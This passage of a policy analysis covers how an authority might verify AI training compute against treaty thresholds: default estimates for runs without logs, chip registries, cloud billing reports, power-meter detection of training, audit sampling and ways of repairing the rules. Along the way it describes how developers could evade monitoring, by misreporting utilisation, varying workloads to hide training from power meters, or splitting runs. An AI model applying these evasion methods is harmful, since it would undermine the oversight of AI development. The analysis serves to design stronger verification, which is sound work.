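At 35 per cent utilisation, the true total is about 5.4 × 10^24. Without logs, the developer is counted as above the threshold, even though this total is well below it. Merely declaring a lower figure would not avoid inspections, so if they would cost the developer $5 million, it should be willing to pay almost that much for good logs.

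The next table compares this rule with the multiplier for the same 100 hypothetical runs. It assumes that every run has 35 per cent utilisation and that the authority still multiplies well-documented figures by 1.02.

| Default for a run without good records | True compute of runs that gain from better records (10^24 FLOP) | Number of runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared figure × 1.37 | 7.3 to 9.8 | 13 |
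| Chip capacity at 60% utilisation | 5.8 to 9.8 | 23 |
| Chip capacity at full speed | 3.5 to 9.8 | 45 |

Because no developer trains at full speed, an authority might assume 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range for language models. The estimate for the developer with 2,000 chips would then be 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold, and the developer would have no reason to produce logs. The authority also has to choose a number format, because assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double the full-speed capacity to 3.1 × 10^25.

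Logs can be false as well. A developer that used 11 × 10^24 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation could get below the threshold by reporting 31 per cent. The capacity default still helps, because this developer has to supply detailed evidence that inspectors can test, instead of a single number.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one such test, called compute accounting. A data centre's operator declares all the work its chips did, and inspectors re-run some of it. They then subtract the total declared compute from the chips' capacity to see whether enough is left over for a prohibited run. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips. A treaty would have to specify which figure counts.

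A capacity default is unworkable for large data centres without accounting that separates training from serving customers. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, so without such accounting the authority would have to presume a new run above the threshold almost every day.

### Who would do the counting

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a registry of AI chips and notes that declaring who owns chips is less sensitive than declaring how they are used. In the draft agreement, governments would list the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any of these chips.

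Finding chips that a government leaves off the list is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. The 2,000 chips in the example fall in the uncertain range.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute from allocation and billing records, and report it twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. Erben and colleagues caution that a cloud company's records give only an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run. A conservative default requires an upper limit, even though it is a weakness when estimating the run's actual size. The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong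 to the same corporate group.

An electricity meter could check the running time. During training, many chips repeat the same cycle of work in step, which gives a data centre's power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracked this rhythm in simulated data. With at least two meter readings a second and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator had falsely declared as serving users but had not otherwise tried to hide.

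They also tested eight ways of hiding a run, and only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle was effective. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small training experiments, the method also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If that result holds for large models, hiding a run that normally takes 11 × 10^24 FLOP would require at least 21 × 10^24 FLOP.

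These results are promising, but a meter shows when chips were training, not how many operations they performed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues compared training with serving users, so their main result does not show that a meter would catch a developer that declares its training as weather research.

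Inspectors could also make it harder to write false logs after the fact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that they record the time and a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of all traffic into and out of a data centre. If a question came up later, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched that traffic.

### Secrets, over-declaration and missing runs

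A developer will compare the money its logs would save with the information they might reveal. Suppose that being above the threshold costs $5 million, and that the logs cost $200,000 to prepare but could reveal a training method worth $10 million. If inspections would reveal less than the logs, the developer will accept the inspections. The authority then oversees the model without learning how much compute the developer used, though this oversight may be enough for safety.

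A treaty makes this problem worse, because the information may reach a rival government. *Article IV*, an earlier version of the draft's rules on training, would have had the treaty's agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under the 2025 text, the agency's successor passes everything it receives to the United States and China so that each can check the other. This strengthens verification but makes an honest declaration riskier.

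The authority could make reporting less intrusive by asking for averages across a whole cluster instead of separate logs for each chip, as Erben and colleagues suggest. They consider chip utilisation less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its training data. Governments have accepted intrusive exchanges before. Under the START I nuclear treaty, the parties shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

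Other developers may declare too much, like the manufacturers that put cancer warnings on guitars. If none of the 100 hypothetical developers produced logs, a default that assumes full speed would put 46 above the threshold, although all of them are below it. Reviewers could not cope with many such cases under the draft agreement, which requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present and approve every monitored run in writing. An authority could discourage needless declarations by requiring the same hardware records from developers above the threshold as from those below it, so that over-declaring saves no work. The problem disappears at a threshold above which training is banned, because a developer that declared too much would have to cancel its run.

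The parties to a treaty are states, so a state would bear the penalty for poor logs even though only its developers hold them. Importers are in a similar position under the EU's carbon border charge, but a state has far more power over a developer than an importer has over a foreign steel plant. A state can make good logs a legal condition of using a large cluster. The United States used its legal power in a similar way in 1998, when it passed a law to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

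The state may not want good logs, however. If its leading developer used 11 × 10^24 FLOP, both the state and the developer benefit from poor records. The draft agreement relies partly on whistleblowers to deal with this. It would override confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and offer those employees asylum abroad.

Neither default affects an undeclared run on chips that the authority doesn't know about, because the 1.37 multiplier needs a figure to multiply and the capacity default needs a list of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, could undermine the first condition.

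The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 35 per cent utilisation, a developer would need about 3,700 chips, or more than 230 such clusters, to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though skilled operators might evade detection. A harsher default could make the problem worse, since a developer without logs would gain more by hiding its chips.

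Among honest developers, smaller ones bear most of the burden. In the five-run example, the rule adds no burden for the developer at 30, which is above the threshold anyway, but the developer at 8 must pay for records or accept inspections. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, so a run of 8 × 10^24 might cost $8 million, and a $400,000 audit would add 5 per cent.

A capacity default spares the very smallest developers. A developer with fewer than about 1,300 H100s would not need logs for a 90-day run, because in a 16-bit format its chips could not reach 10^25 FLOP in that time even at full speed. A developer that rents its chips could also get most of the records from its cloud provider.

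### Repairing the rule

To prevent splitting, the authority could add up runs that contribute to the same model, including runs by affiliated companies. The developer that divided its work into two runs of 5.5 would then have to declare 11. The draft agreement applies its limits to each training run, and its definitions do not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Ten rounds of further training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay below the limit of 10^23 but would total 9 × 10^23. The authority can add up only the runs it can connect, so cloud companies would have to share information about customers that use more than one provider, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends.

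Graduated duties would reduce the benefit of understating. Ignoring the multiplier, suppose each 10^24 FLOP a developer hides costs it $2 million in forged records and legal risk. If duties worth $5 million all begin at 10^25, every developer up to 1.25 × 10^25 gains by declaring a figure below the threshold. If the duties instead rise steadily from nothing at 5 × 10^24 to $5 million at 1.5 × 10^25, hiding 10^24 FLOP saves only $500,000, so no developer gains by understating. Every developer in that range would also have some reason to document a lower figure. A ban can't be graduated, but a treaty can add lighter duties below it, as the draft agreement does by starting monitoring at a hundredth of the banned amount.

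Large training runs are rare enough that an authority could audit a much higher share of them than a tax office can of firms. It should choose which runs to audit by chip capacity, because developers can adjust the compute they declare. If a developer used 11 × 10^24 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation but declared 7.2 × 10^24, its declaration would imply 23 per cent utilisation, which is low but still within the usual range. The authority would therefore have to examine the logs to detect the lie.

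Auditors can check a sample of a company's jobs instead of every one. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies describe about 30 projects they classify as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. The same method could test whether compute a developer leaves out of its declaration went to other work.

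Audits also need to be hard to block. The draft agreement provides for continuous checks at declared sites, but an inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of both the United States and China. Either could therefore refuse an inspection on its own territory.

Developers and governments also need time to correct a declaration before the default applies. Governments had six weeks under the Kyoto Protocol, while the draft agreement gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. The shorter period makes sense for a large cluster, because 100,000 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day and would pass 10^25 in less than four days. But a small developer might struggle to collect records from several cloud companies in that time.

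Much of the correction could happen before training starts. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification when a developer commits its chips, typically three to four weeks before training. Reviewers could point out gaps then, before the run uses any compute. If they found a problem later, they could let the run continue up to a fixed amount of compute while the developer responded.

The chance to correct should cover missing records but not deliberately false figures. Otherwise the developer at 11 could declare 7.2 and revise the figure, without penalty, only if someone objected.
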